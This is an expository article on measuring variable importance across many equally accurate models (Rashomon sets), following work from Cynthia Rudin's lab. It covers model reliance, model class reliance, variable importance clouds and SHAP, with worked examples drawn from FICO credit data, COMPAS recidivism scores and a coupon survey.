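# Variable importance across many good models: the work of Cynthia Rudin's lab

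## Why one accurate model cannot settle which variables matter

Variable importance measures how much a prediction model's accuracy depends on each of its inputs. A bank that predicts loan defaults may want to know whether its predictions depend mainly on applicants' debts or on how often they have recently applied for credit. Scientists use the same measures to look for risk factors and to decide which data are worth collecting. Analysts usually fit one model that predicts well and report which variables it uses. But a second analyst could fit a different model to the same data and find that it predicts just as well while depending on other variables. Because the two models are equally accurate, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one list of variables to the other.

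This happens with real data. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on credit histories released by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, to predict who would default on a loan. They then scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much each model's error grew. In the table, 1.18 means the error grew by 18%, and 1.00 means it did not grow.

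| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in last 6 months | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees added up) | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (a curved boundary between classes) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model (small scores combined) | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

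The four models' accuracies differ by at most 1.5 points, while each accuracy varies by about two points between test sets. Yet revolving credit burden is the most important variable in the logistic regression and has no importance in the additive model. The table includes only one model from each of four methods, so it shows that good models differ in which variables matter, but not how much they could differ.

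Cynthia Rudin's lab at Duke University has worked on this problem with various collaborators. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) supplied most of the basic definitions. Aaron Fisher was then at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, and Francesca Dominici is a biostatistician at Harvard. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) covered the importance of all variables jointly. Jiayun Dong came from Duke's economics department. Jon Donnelly and Srikar Katta, both at Duke, share the lead on two later papers. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) deals with results that change from sample to sample, and *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) deals with unmeasured variables.

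### The Rashomon effect and the Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same incident. His simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations, which contain fourteen different variables in total, only one of which appears in more than one equation.

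The effect also occurs with decision trees and neural networks. Breiman found that deleting a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, on data with three variables, produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's 2001 paper quotes a 1989 statistics textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder had already warned that data often support several models almost equally. She adds that the effect is strong where outcomes are noisy, as with loan defaults or criminal reoffending, and may be weaker where the inputs determine the answer, as with whether a photograph contains a chair.

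Breiman's own remedy was to combine many competing models into one. Fisher and colleagues reply that this may only move the problem up a level, because many different combinations may also fit the data equally well. They propose to keep the good models apart and study them as a set, which takes three definitions:

- The *model class* is the set of models an analyst is willing to consider, such as all linear models or all small decision trees.
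- The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. Squared error is a common choice.
- The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance, written ε, of a reference model or of the best model.

The papers set the tolerance in different ways. Fisher and colleagues add ε to the loss of a reference model fixed in advance, which could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. Dong and Rudin set the tolerance as a percentage of the best loss. The 2023 paper on the Rashomon Importance Distribution adds a fixed amount to the best loss, and the 2025 paper on UNIVERSE sets an absolute ceiling. In every case, somebody has to decide how much extra loss is acceptable, and a larger tolerance admits more models and leaves more room for them to disagree.

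### Model reliance

To compare the models in the set, an analyst needs to measure how much each one depends on a variable. Fisher and colleagues call their measure *model reliance* rather than "importance" because it describes how a model achieves its accuracy.

The calculation for a variable X1 goes as follows. Take two cases at random. Keep the outcome and all the other variables of one case, but replace its X1 with the X1 of the other. Let the model predict the outcome from this mixture, record the loss, and average over random pairs. Then divide by the model's ordinary loss:

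model reliance on X1 = (loss with X1 switched between random pairs) ÷ (ordinary loss)

Switching keeps the distribution of X1's values the same but removes all its information about the outcome. A reliance of 2 means the loss doubles, and a reliance of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable. Reliance can fall below 1, for instance when a model treats X1 and the outcome as positively related although the true relation is negative. In many such cases, the class contains another model that has a reliance of exactly 1 and predicts at least as well.

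One can also subtract the ordinary loss instead of dividing by it, in which case 0 means no reliance. Dong and Rudin allow either form, depending on the application, and the UNIVERSE experiments use the difference.

The idea comes from Breiman's random forests, where a variable's importance is the loss of accuracy after one random shuffle of its values. Fisher and colleagues average over all ordered pairs of different cases, which number 999,000 in a dataset of 1,000 cases. For linear models, they derive a shortcut whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cases.

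### An example with two variables

A small example shows how far reliance can move while accuracy barely changes. Let X1 and X2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they are close to being two readings of the same thing. The outcome is

Y = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of both variables. The model class is all linear models, and the loss is squared error.

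The best model uses the true weights, 0.5 and 0.5. Its only error is the noise, so its loss is 1.00. When X1 is replaced with another case's value, the prediction shifts by half the gap between the two values. The values are independent, so the gap has variance 2, and the shift adds 0.5² × 2 = 0.50 to the loss. Reliance on X1 is therefore 1.50 ÷ 1.00 = 1.50, and by symmetry reliance on X2 is the same.

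If the model instead predicts Y by X1 alone, with a weight of 1, its error is the noise plus half the difference between X2 and X1. Because the two variables are so alike, that difference has a variance of only 0.2, and half of it adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, bringing the loss to 1.05. Switching X1 raises the loss far more here, because it cuts every connection between the prediction and the outcome. The loss becomes the variance of Y, which is 1.95, plus the variance of the prediction, which is 1, for a total of 2.95. Reliance on X1 is therefore 2.95 ÷ 1.05 = 2.81, while reliance on X2 is 1.00 because the model doesn't use X2.

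| Model | Loss | Reliance on X1 | Reliance on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| X1 only | 1.05 | 2.81 | 1.00 |
| X2 only | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.81 |

In the difference version, the reliances on X1 are 0.50, 1.90 and 0.

All three models have a loss within 5% of the best, so they all belong to the Rashomon set for a 5% tolerance. One analyst could report that only X1 matters, and another that only X2 does. The result of a method such as SHAP, which divides a single model's prediction among its inputs, also depends on which model the analyst fit.

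With unlimited data, the analysts could pick the model with the lowest loss, because the true model is in the class. With a test set of 100 cases, and normally distributed variables and noise, the 0.05 gap in loss is about as large as its own standard error, so the X1-only model would beat the true one roughly one time in seven. There are also countless other good models between these three. Fisher and colleagues call the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a variable among all the good models "model class reliance", and finding it requires a search through the whole set.

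### Dropping a variable and refitting

Many analysts instead measure importance by fitting a model with all the variables, refitting without X1, and comparing the two losses. The difference in loss does not measure how much either model relies on X1. Fisher and colleagues call it *algorithm reliance*, because the two models share only the fitting algorithm.

In the example, refitting without X1 gives a model that uses X2 with a weight of 0.95 and has a loss of 1.0475. Removing X1 raises the loss by less than 5% because X2 substitutes for it. Removing X2 instead raises the loss by the same amount. If an analyst concluded that both variables were dispensable and dropped them, the loss would rise to 1.95. In their 2023 paper, Donnelly and colleagues make the stronger claim that performance will not change at all if other variables correlate with the one removed. That is strictly true only for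 a perfect substitute, but a correlation of 0.9 is close enough to make a variable that carries half the signal look unimportant.

Algorithm reliance is useful for deciding whether to stop collecting X1 while still collecting X2, but it is the wrong tool for a model already in use. If somebody starts recording X1 carelessly, the effect depends on how much that particular model relies on X1. Scrambling X1 completely would raise the loss by 50% for the best model and by 181% for the X1-only model.

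### Scrambling and impossible combinations

Model reliance has its own problem with correlated variables. Switching X1 between random cases breaks its link with the outcome, as intended, but also breaks its link with X2. The model then has to predict for combinations that rarely occur. If the variables in the example are normally distributed, X1 and X2 differ by more than 1.34 in about three in 1,000 real cases, but in about a third of cases after switching. With other variables, the combinations can be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. A flexible model has had no data to learn from there, so its measured reliance may partly reflect arbitrary behaviour in situations that will never arise. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a similar 2007 argument by Hooker that tests of a model should give more weight to likely circumstances.

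They address this with *conditional model reliance*, which switches X1 only between cases that have the same value of X2 and again divides the resulting loss by the ordinary loss. This keeps the joint pattern of X1 and X2 intact, so no impossible combinations appear. The model loses only the information in X1 that X2 does not also contain.

In the example with normal variables, X1 equals 0.9·X2 plus a remainder with variance 0.19, and the conditional version switches only this remainder between cases. The X1-only model's loss after switching is 1.24, the sum of four parts: 1 from the noise, 0.19 from the remainder switched in from another case, 0.0475 from the case's own remainder, which still affects Y, and 0.0025 from a slight mismatch in the weight on X2. Dividing by the model's original loss of 1.05 gives a reliance on X1 of 1.18, down from 2.81. Reliance falls from 1.50 to 1.095 for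 the best model and stays at 1.00 for the X2-only model, so the three models still disagree, but by much less.

This meets the objection about impossible combinations, but it changes the question. The X1-only model uses only X1, so a figure of 1.18 would be badly misleading as a description of how that model works. It accurately describes how little the model's performance would suffer if X1 kept only the information already in X2. When variables overlap heavily, it makes sense to report both figures, and to treat a high ordinary reliance with more caution when the model is flexible.

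The conditional version is also harder to estimate, because pairs of cases that match on every other variable may be rare. If X2 is continuous, there may be no exact matches. Fisher and colleagues describe a few ways around this. An analyst can keep all the pairs and weight each by how likely its combination of values is, so that impossible combinations get zero weight, but this requires knowing or estimating those probabilities. Exact matching doesn't require them, and works when the other variables are few and take only a handful of values.

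When variables are continuous or numerous, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposes predicting X1 from the other variables and switching only the part left unexplained, as in the calculation above. This method, called imputation, requires no matching, but it assumes that the unexplained part is independent of the other variables. If X1 were income and X2 were age, and incomes varied more among older people, the assumption would fail and the switched values could again be unrealistic. For simplicity, Fisher and colleagues develop the rest of their theory for ordinary model reliance, and suggest that similar results could hold for conditional model reliance.

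## Model class reliance: the range of importance among good models

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines model class reliance (MCR) as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a variable among the models in the Rashomon set.

In the two-variable example, with the best model as the reference and a 5% tolerance, the range for X1 runs from about 1.00 to 2.81. Of the infinitely many linear models in the Rashomon set, the X1-only model has the highest reliance on X1. At the lower end, a few models give X1 a slightly negative weight and have a reliance of 0.998, which is effectively none. By symmetry, X2 has the same range.

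### What each end of the range means

If the upper end of the range is low, no good model relies much on X1, so an analyst can drop the variable with little effect on performance. For example, an upper end of 1.02 means that replacing X1 with random values would raise any good model's loss by at most 2%. When the lower end is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on X1, so the variable is worth measuring and modelling carefully.

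In the example, the range for X1 runs from near 1 to a high value, so some good models use X1 heavily and others do without it. An analyst who wants to avoid X1, perhaps because it is sensitive or expensive to collect, can choose a model that doesn't use it. But the range describes one variable at a time. X1 and X2 both have a lower end of about 1.00, yet every good model uses at least one of them.

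In *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, Smith, Mansilla and Goulding (2020) built a dataset in which the outcome depends on whether two yes/no variables, A and B, differ. A third variable, C, is an exact copy of B. A perfect model must use A, and scrambling A always lowers its accuracy by 50 percentage points, so A's range is 50 to 50. The model can use either B or C, so each has a range of 0 to 50.

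The range depends on the model class but not on the fitting algorithm. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) reports that importance can differ substantially between classes, so a range from one class may be incomplete. The definition allows a mixed class, such as all linear models together with all small decision trees, although the range is then harder to compute.

### Estimating the range from a sample

Model class reliance is defined using losses in the whole population, but an analyst has only a sample. The obvious estimate uses the sample to measure each model's loss and its reliance on the variable, then takes the lowest and highest reliance among the models that do well. But a model that is good in the population may do badly in the sample and be left out, and the reliance measured for a model that is included may be wrong.

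Fisher and colleagues handle both errors with an "outer" bound. They first enlarge the tolerance to

ε + 2B·√(ln(3/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of cases, δ is the accepted chance of error, and B is the most by which a model's loss can differ from the reference model's on a single case. With high probability, the enlarged set contains the population's most reliant and least reliant good models. They then widen the range at each end by a margin for error in measuring reliance. A flexible class needs no extra correction, because it puts more models into the sample's Rashomon set and so widens the range by itself.

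The outer bound can't show whether the estimated range is too wide. The most reliant model in the sample may have a low loss only because it has overfitted, or it may be the model whose reliance the sample overstates most. The inner bound therefore uses a smaller tolerance, which narrows the range. This bound requires a limit on the complexity of the class, which Fisher and colleagues measure by the number of models needed so that every model in the class is close to at least one of them. If the inner and outer tolerances give similar ranges, the sample's range is a sensible estimate of the population's.

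These bounds are too wide to use as confidence intervals. Suppose there are 2,873 cases, the loss on each lies between 0 and 1, and good models have an average loss of about 0.3. A 10% tolerance is 0.03, but the outer bound raises it by 0.053 for a 5% chance of error. The margin then adds about 1.3 to the upper end. Fisher and colleagues call the intervals impractically large and use the theorems only to justify the sample's range as an estimate.

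They use the bootstrap to compute confidence intervals. They set aside part of the data to fix the reference model, draw 500 bootstrap samples from the rest, and compute both ends of the importance range in each. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends. This method has less theoretical support than the bounds, but it gives usable intervals.

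### Finding the extreme models

Since the Rashomon set is usually infinite, nobody can check its models one by one. To find the upper end, Fisher and colleagues look for the model that minimises

ordinary loss − g × (loss with X1 switched),

where g is a small positive number. When g is 0, the answer is simply the best model. A larger g rewards a model for doing badly when X1 is switched, so the answer moves towards models that rely more on X1, and their ordinary loss goes up. A binary search finds the g at which the ordinary loss just reaches the permitted ceiling.

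In the two-variable example, g = 0.03 gives weights of about 0.70 on X1 and 0.30 on X2, with a loss of 1.008. At g = 0.051, the result is almost exactly the X1-only model, whose loss is at the ceiling of 1.05. Its reliance on X1, 2.81, is the upper end of the range.

Finding the lower end means minimising the switched loss plus a multiple of the ordinary loss. This is often no harder than fitting a model, because it is the same as minimising the average loss on a larger, reweighted dataset of real and switched cases. The upper end is harder because it involves subtracting a loss, and the resulting surface can have many separate low points. Both ends are still easy to compute for linear models with squared error. Kernel models, which predict a case from its similarity to a set of stored cases, take more work. Neural networks were still an open problem in 2019, because no method reliably finds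 the true minimum of even their ordinary loss.

Smith and colleagues extended MCR to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their method starts from a fitted forest and substitutes X1 wherever it would split the data in the same way as the variable a tree already uses. It then replaces each tree with the tree in the forest that makes the same predictions and relies most on X1. Reversing both steps to minimize reliance on X1 gives the lower end of the MCR range.

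In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020), one referee pointed out that forests predict well because their trees differ, while both steps of the method make the trees more alike. The extreme forests might therefore do worse on new data than on the data used to find them, and could fall outside the Rashomon set. The referee suggested checking them on another test set.

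Another referee wanted a comparison with simple refitting, which estimates the lower end of the range from a model without X1 and the upper end from a model with only X1. In the two-variable example, refitting would give 1.00 and 2.72, close to the true range. It works less well when X1 alone predicts poorly, because the X1-only model is then not a good model. The referee proposed fixing this by fitting further models to the remaining errors. For small decision trees, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) avoids the search by listing every good tree.

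### When the model class is wrong

Analysts often want to know how much the data-generating process itself relies on a variable. MCR can be used to answer this even if the model class does not contain the true function, as long as it contains a good model with the same reliance on the variable as the true function.

Fisher and colleagues tested how far this holds in a simulation. The outcome was x1 + 2·x2 − γ(x1² + x2²) plus noise, where x1 and x2 were correlated, and the model class contained only linear models. A larger γ makes this class less suitable. For comparison, they used a standard bootstrap, which fits one linear model to each resample and records its reliance.

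With samples of 400 and 800 cases, the MCR intervals kept their intended 95% coverage of the true reliance up to γ = 0.3, where the standard bootstrap began to fail. Both methods failed from γ = 0.4. The MCR intervals were more robust, but about two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals.

The failures occurred mainly because no good linear model had the right reliance any more. Sampling error was not the main cause, since at least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals contained the population's MCR in every setting. More data generally made the coverage errors worse, because both methods' intervals narrowed around a biased answer.

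### The COMPAS study

Fisher and colleagues applied MCR to COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica had published the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and argued that COMPAS was biased against Black people. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but it could use proxies for race.

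The study examined models that predict COMPAS's violent-recidivism score, not whether a defendant reoffends. It covered 3,373 defendants whose records listed them as African-American or Caucasian. One group of inputs was race and sex, and the other was age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. Fisher and colleagues used 500 defendants to set up a class of kernel models and a reference model, and the other 2,873 to estimate reliance. The tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated loss.

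| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after refitting without the group, relative to the full model | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| MCR | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models do not use race and sex at all, and scrambling the two raises the loss of any good model by at most 56%. For the reference model, the increase is 9%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score, and matter less than the other three inputs. The estimated ranges for these two groups of inputs do not overlap, but their bootstrap intervals overlap between 1.62 and 1.73, so the ranking is a little less certain than the estimates alone suggest.

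A reliance of 3.61 on age, priors and charge is the highest of any model in the class, including the bad ones. The limit on the models' complexity sets this maximum, so COMPAS itself could rely on these inputs more.

### Does the result carry over to COMPAS?

Drawing conclusions about COMPAS from these models requires an assumption similar to the one in the simulation, that the class contains a good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS itself is a kernel model, but there are reasons to doubt it.

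One problem is that COMPAS reproduces its own score without error, so its ordinary loss is zero and the reliance ratio is undefined. The assumption makes better sense if it refers to the average COMPAS score of defendants who share the same five measured inputs. A low range for race then limits how much the average score differs between Black and white defendants who are alike in the other inputs. It does not limit how strongly COMPAS depends on an unmeasured proxy. If answers to a question about finding work had a correlation of 0.3 with race, race could account for only 9% of the variation in those answers, so COMPAS could depend strongly on the question while every good model depended only slightly on race.

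The missing information is substantial. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with 137 variables. According to the COMPAS documentation, the violence score combines age and age at first arrest with subscales for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. Rudin, Wang and Coker could obtain none of the 12 items on work and education.

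They also criticise other researchers for explaining COMPAS with ProPublica's limited data. If age is correlated with missing survey answers, a fitted model will use age to make up for them, and may therefore use age quite differently from COMPAS. This criticism also applies to the MCR study, which Rudin co-authored, though they do not direct it there. In later experiments on missing variables, Donnelly and colleagues found that allowing only for the choice among good models was not enough for the range to include a variable's true importance.

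Measured proxies for race are a separate problem, because the study leaves prior offences in place when it scrambles race. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a model can give them higher scores because of their records and still have a reliance of 1.00 on race. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior misdemeanour convictions may work this way. A NeurIPS referee raised the same concern about Smith and colleagues' paper, noting that a model without race could still discriminate if its other inputs predict race accurately.

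The study does support the narrower claim that race and sex add limited information about the score once age, priors and charge are known. Rudin, Wang and Coker found similar evidence for the violence score. They estimated the part of that score that depends on age, subtracted it, and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history and age. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2–3%. ProPublica's regression had given race a large weight, but it assumed that the score changes linearly with age, which the evidence from Rudin and her coauthors contradicts. They accept that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction.

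Smith and colleagues repeated the MCR analysis with random forests and also found that a model can perform well without race. Their results for age were less stable across tolerances. At the original study's tolerance, other variables could partly replace age in a forest, but at zero tolerance the range for age was very different.

### The choice of tolerance

Because the analyst chooses the tolerance, one might object that the analyst also chooses the answer. The two-variable example shows how much is at stake:

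| Tolerance | MCR for X1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 to 1.50 |
| 1% | 1.16 to 2.00 |
| 5% | 1.00 to 2.81 |
| 10% | 0.97 to 3.49 |

Every good model relies on X1 at a tolerance of 1%, but some do not at 5%, because the best model without X1 enters the Rashomon set at 4.75%.

There is no standard rule for choosing the tolerance. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tried a series of values and settled on 15% of the best error as a stable midpoint. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) recommends using held-out data to choose it, and used the tolerance at which the good models' average accuracy peaked. On the COMPAS data, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) found that a tolerance of 0.1 admitted more than 20,000 decision trees, and that importance ranges generally widened as the tolerance grew.

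Much of the difficulty comes from using the tolerance for two different purposes. If an analyst wants to keep every model that could be the best one given the limited data, the tolerance should shrink as the sample grows. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) proposes such a rule, based on a confidence interval around the lowest loss. Fisher and colleagues show that, for a correctly specified model and a suitable loss, one choice of tolerance reproduces a standard confidence interval. In the example, if the noise variance is known, that tolerance is about 3.8% for 100 cases and 0.38% for 1,000. If we ignore sampling error in the losses, the range for X1 narrows from 1.01–2.62 with 100 cases to 1.27–1.79 with 1,000.

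The other purpose is to describe all the models that would be acceptable in practice. If a hospital would accept a 5% higher loss in exchange for a simpler model, 5% is the right tolerance regardless of how many patients it has data on. This purpose fits MCR better because MCR describes what good models can do. The analyst should still justify the tolerance and show how it affects the results. Fisher and colleagues' search helps because it gives bounds for every tolerance at once, though the bounds are tightest near the chosen one. Fisher and colleagues plot the COMPAS results across tolerances, and an analyst can report the tolerance at which a conclusion would change.

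### Correlated variables and wide ranges

When variables overlap, the MCR range can be so wide that it seems uninformative. For example, a range of 1.00 to 2.81 for X1 is consistent with anything from no reliance to very heavy reliance. Donnelly and colleagues add that MCR gives only the possible values and no estimate of the variable's importance.

Fisher and colleagues reply that the wide range is correct, because models can predict well by relying on either variable. They suggest using the range of conditional model reliance instead to learn how much X1 contributes that X2 does not. In the example, that range is only 1.00 to 1.18, so no good model gets much from X1 that it could not get from X2.

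An analyst can also switch overlapping variables together as a group, as the COMPAS study did. For X1 and X2 as a pair, the range is 2.39 to 3.22, so every good model relies heavily on the pair. This cannot be seen from the separate ranges. Grouping requires the analyst to know which variables belong together, and it hides how reliance on one falls as reliance on the other rises. Dong and Rudin keep that information by recording each good model's reliance on all the variables at once.

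## Variable importance clouds, and what they imply for SHAP

Dong and Rudin represent each model in the Rashomon set as a point whose coordinates are the model's reliance on each variable. The set of these points is the variable importance cloud (VIC). MCR gives only the cloud's range along each axis.

In the two-variable example, the cloud contains the points (1.50, 1.50) for the best model, (2.81, 1.00) for the X1-only model and (1.00, 2.81) for the X2-only model. It slopes downwards, so X1 matters more in the models where X2 matters less. The cloud contains no good model at (1.00, 1.00), which would use neither variable, or at (2.81, 2.81), which would rely heavily on both, although the separate ranges would allow both points.

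Nobody can draw a cloud with more than three dimensions, so Dong and Rudin plot the variables two at a time and call the plots variable importance diagrams. Six variables give 15 diagrams. A downward slope suggests that two variables can replace each other, and an upward slope suggests that one matters only when the other does. But the diagrams can miss relationships among three or more variables. If three variables carry the same information, a model can drop any two of them but not all three, and no diagram shows that limit.

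### The shape of the cloud

For linear models with squared error, the weights of the good models fill an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) centred on the best model. If the variables are uncorrelated, the difference version of reliance on a variable is simply twice its covariance with the outcome, multiplied by its weight. The cloud is therefore an ellipsoid too, with its axes parallel to the coordinate axes. When all the variables and the outcome have variance 1, the reliance of good models on a variable lies within

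2ρ² ± 2ρ·√(ε·L),

where ρ is the variable's correlation with the outcome, taken as positive, L is the lowest loss, and ε is the tolerance as a fraction of L.

Dong and Rudin give an example with two variables whose correlations with the outcome are 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest possible loss is 1 − 0.16 − 0.25 = 0.59. Among models with a loss within 5% of that, reliance is 0.32 ± 0.14 on the first variable and 0.50 ± 0.17 on the second. Neither range includes zero, so every good model uses both variables.

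Correlation between the variables bends the cloud, because the formula for reliance gains a term that multiplies their weights together:

reliance on X1 = 2·Cov(Y, X1)·β1 − 2·Cov(X1, X2)·β1·β2,

where β1 and β2 are the weights. In the two-variable example, the best model's weights are exactly halfway between those of the X1-only and X2-only models. The single-variable models have difference-based reliances of (1.90, 0) and (0, 1.90), so without bending the best model would lie at (0.95, 0.95). It actually lies at (0.50, 0.50). A model that uses both variables loses less when one is scrambled, because the other still carries much of the same information.

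Dong and Rudin also approximate bent clouds with ellipsoids. In their illustrations, the approximation is close when the correlation between the two variables is 0.2 and poor when it is 0.5. The approximation also works better for small tolerances, because the good models' weights then differ less.

### Sampling the good models

The Rashomon set for logistic regression has no exact formula, so Dong and Rudin sample it. They draw 500 sets of weights from a box around the best model and discard those whose loss is too high. They fit an ellipsoid to the rest, draw 500 more from a slightly larger ellipsoid, and repeat until the fitted ellipsoid's boundary stabilizes.

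For decision trees with yes/no variables, Dong and Rudin can search the set of good models directly. Four such variables divide the cases into 16 groups, and there are 65,536 ways to assign a yes/no prediction to each group. The best tree predicts the majority outcome in every group. They then reverse that tree's predictions, alone and in combination, starting with the changes that reduce accuracy least, until the loss exceeds the limit.

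### Three experiments

The first experiment uses records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County to predict, from six yes/no variables, whether they reoffended within two years. The MCR study predicted their COMPAS scores instead. Among good logistic regressions, reliance reaches about 1.13 for prior offences and about 1.05 for both race and being under 20. Some good models don't rely on race, and some don't rely on prior offences. When reliance on race is near its maximum, reliance on prior offences is only 1.025 to 1.075.

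Dong and Rudin conclude that race tends to matter only when prior offences do not. Part of their evidence is that the edge of the diagram slopes slightly downwards. This is weak evidence by itself, because even an untilted ellipse slopes downwards at its upper right. They also note that few sampled models do without prior offences, while many do without gender. These counts depend partly on the sampling method, so they don't show how common such models are in the whole set.

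Good decision trees that use at most four variables show a similar trade-off between race and prior offences, but gender matters more than age in these trees. Their points in the variable importance cloud form separate clusters because reversing the prediction for one group changes the loss abruptly.

The coupon experiment is also in the supplement to the 2020 journal version, *Exploring the cloud of variable importance*. Its models use survey data from 752 people about hypothetical trips to predict whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. The table shows the range of reliance among good logistic regressions, and two of those models.

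| Variable | Range | Best model | Model least reliant on "noUrgentPlace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroCoffee (never drinks coffee) | 1.19–1.31 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| noUrgentPlace (no urgent destination) | 1.06–1.16 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| sameDirection (shop is on the way) | 1.03–1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| expOneDay (coupon expires in a day) | 1.00–1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| withFriends | 1.00–1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| male | 1.00–1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
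| sunny | 1.00–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every good model relies on whether the person drinks coffee, and none relies much on gender. Dong and Rudin suppose that an analyst distrusts "noUrgentPlace" because the survey never put anyone in an urgent situation. Switching to the good model that relies on it least raises the loss by about 3% and reduces reliance on it from 1.10 to 1.06. The other variables only partly make up for the reduced reliance, and every good model relies on "noUrgentPlace" to some extent.

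The third experiment classifies 1,572 photographs of cats and dogs. VGG16, a neural network already trained on images, turns each photograph into 512 numbers, and a logistic regression uses 61 of them. Its accuracy on the training images is about 74%, close to the 75% of a small neural network. Dong and Rudin sampled 417 good models and sorted them into four clusters. They then took one model from each cluster and altered a photograph to raise that model's predicted probability of a dog. The changes added something like a dog's head above the animal's body for two of the models, and an eye for the other two. This suggests that good image models also differ in what they rely on, but 417 samples are few for 61 weights and probably miss the most extreme models.

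### What SHAP measures

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, explains a single prediction by dividing the difference between it and the model's average prediction among the input variables. The calculation starts with no variables known and reveals the case's values one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The averages are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's earnings among its members.

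Analysts usually summarise a whole model by averaging the absolute SHAP values over many cases. This average measures how much a variable changes the predictions, while model reliance measures how much it affects the loss. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.5 to a variable that is pure noise. The variable's average absolute SHAP value is above zero because it changes the predictions, but its model reliance is 1.00 because scrambling it makes the predictions no worse.

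The calculation also needs values for the variables not yet revealed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe the common approach, which takes these values from other cases in a background dataset. This ignores correlation with the variables already revealed, so it can create the same impossible combinations as scrambling. The alternative is to use values that are likely given what has been revealed.

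The choice matters for a case in the two-variable example with X1 = X2 = 1. All three models predict 1.0, and their average prediction is 0. If the variables are normally distributed, the credit for X1 is:

| Model | Variables replaced independently | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X1 only | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| X2 only | 0.00 | 0.45 |

In each case, X2 gets the rest of the 1.0. The 0.45 in the last row is an average. Learning that X1 is 1 raises the expected value of X2 to 0.9, so X1 gets 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. The correlation-respecting version makes the three models look alike, but only by crediting part of the X2-only model's prediction to X1, which that model doesn't use.

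### What one model's SHAP values can show

SHAP values describe a model and are computed from its predictions and the background data, without the actual outcomes. Equally accurate models can have different SHAP values, so a single model's values can't show which variables matter in the data-generating process. An analyst who fitted the X1-only model would attribute all the importance to X1, although X1 and X2 contribute equally to the outcome.

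This is more serious when the good models differ more. In Dong and Rudin's uncorrelated example, the good models' weights on the two variables range over 0.4 ± 0.17 and 0.5 ± 0.17. Any one of these models would correctly show that both variables matter, though it might rank them wrongly.

An auditor often wants to know instead why a particular model made a particular decision. If a bank refuses a loan using the X1-only model, then X1 drove the refusal, whatever other models would have used. For studying that model, the version of SHAP that replaces variables independently is better suited. The other version would credit X2 with 0.45, which would be a serious mistake if X2 were the applicant's race. Other good models still matter in judging whether the bank should have chosen this one, especially if an equally accurate model avoids a sensitive variable.

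Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects even to this use. She mainly criticizes fitting a second, simpler model to imitate a black box. The imitation can't be completely faithful, because then it could replace the original. If it is wrong for one case in ten, nobody knows which explanations to trust. It may also predict well using different variables from the black box, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have done with race. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can understand directly, and she considers a rule that would bar black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

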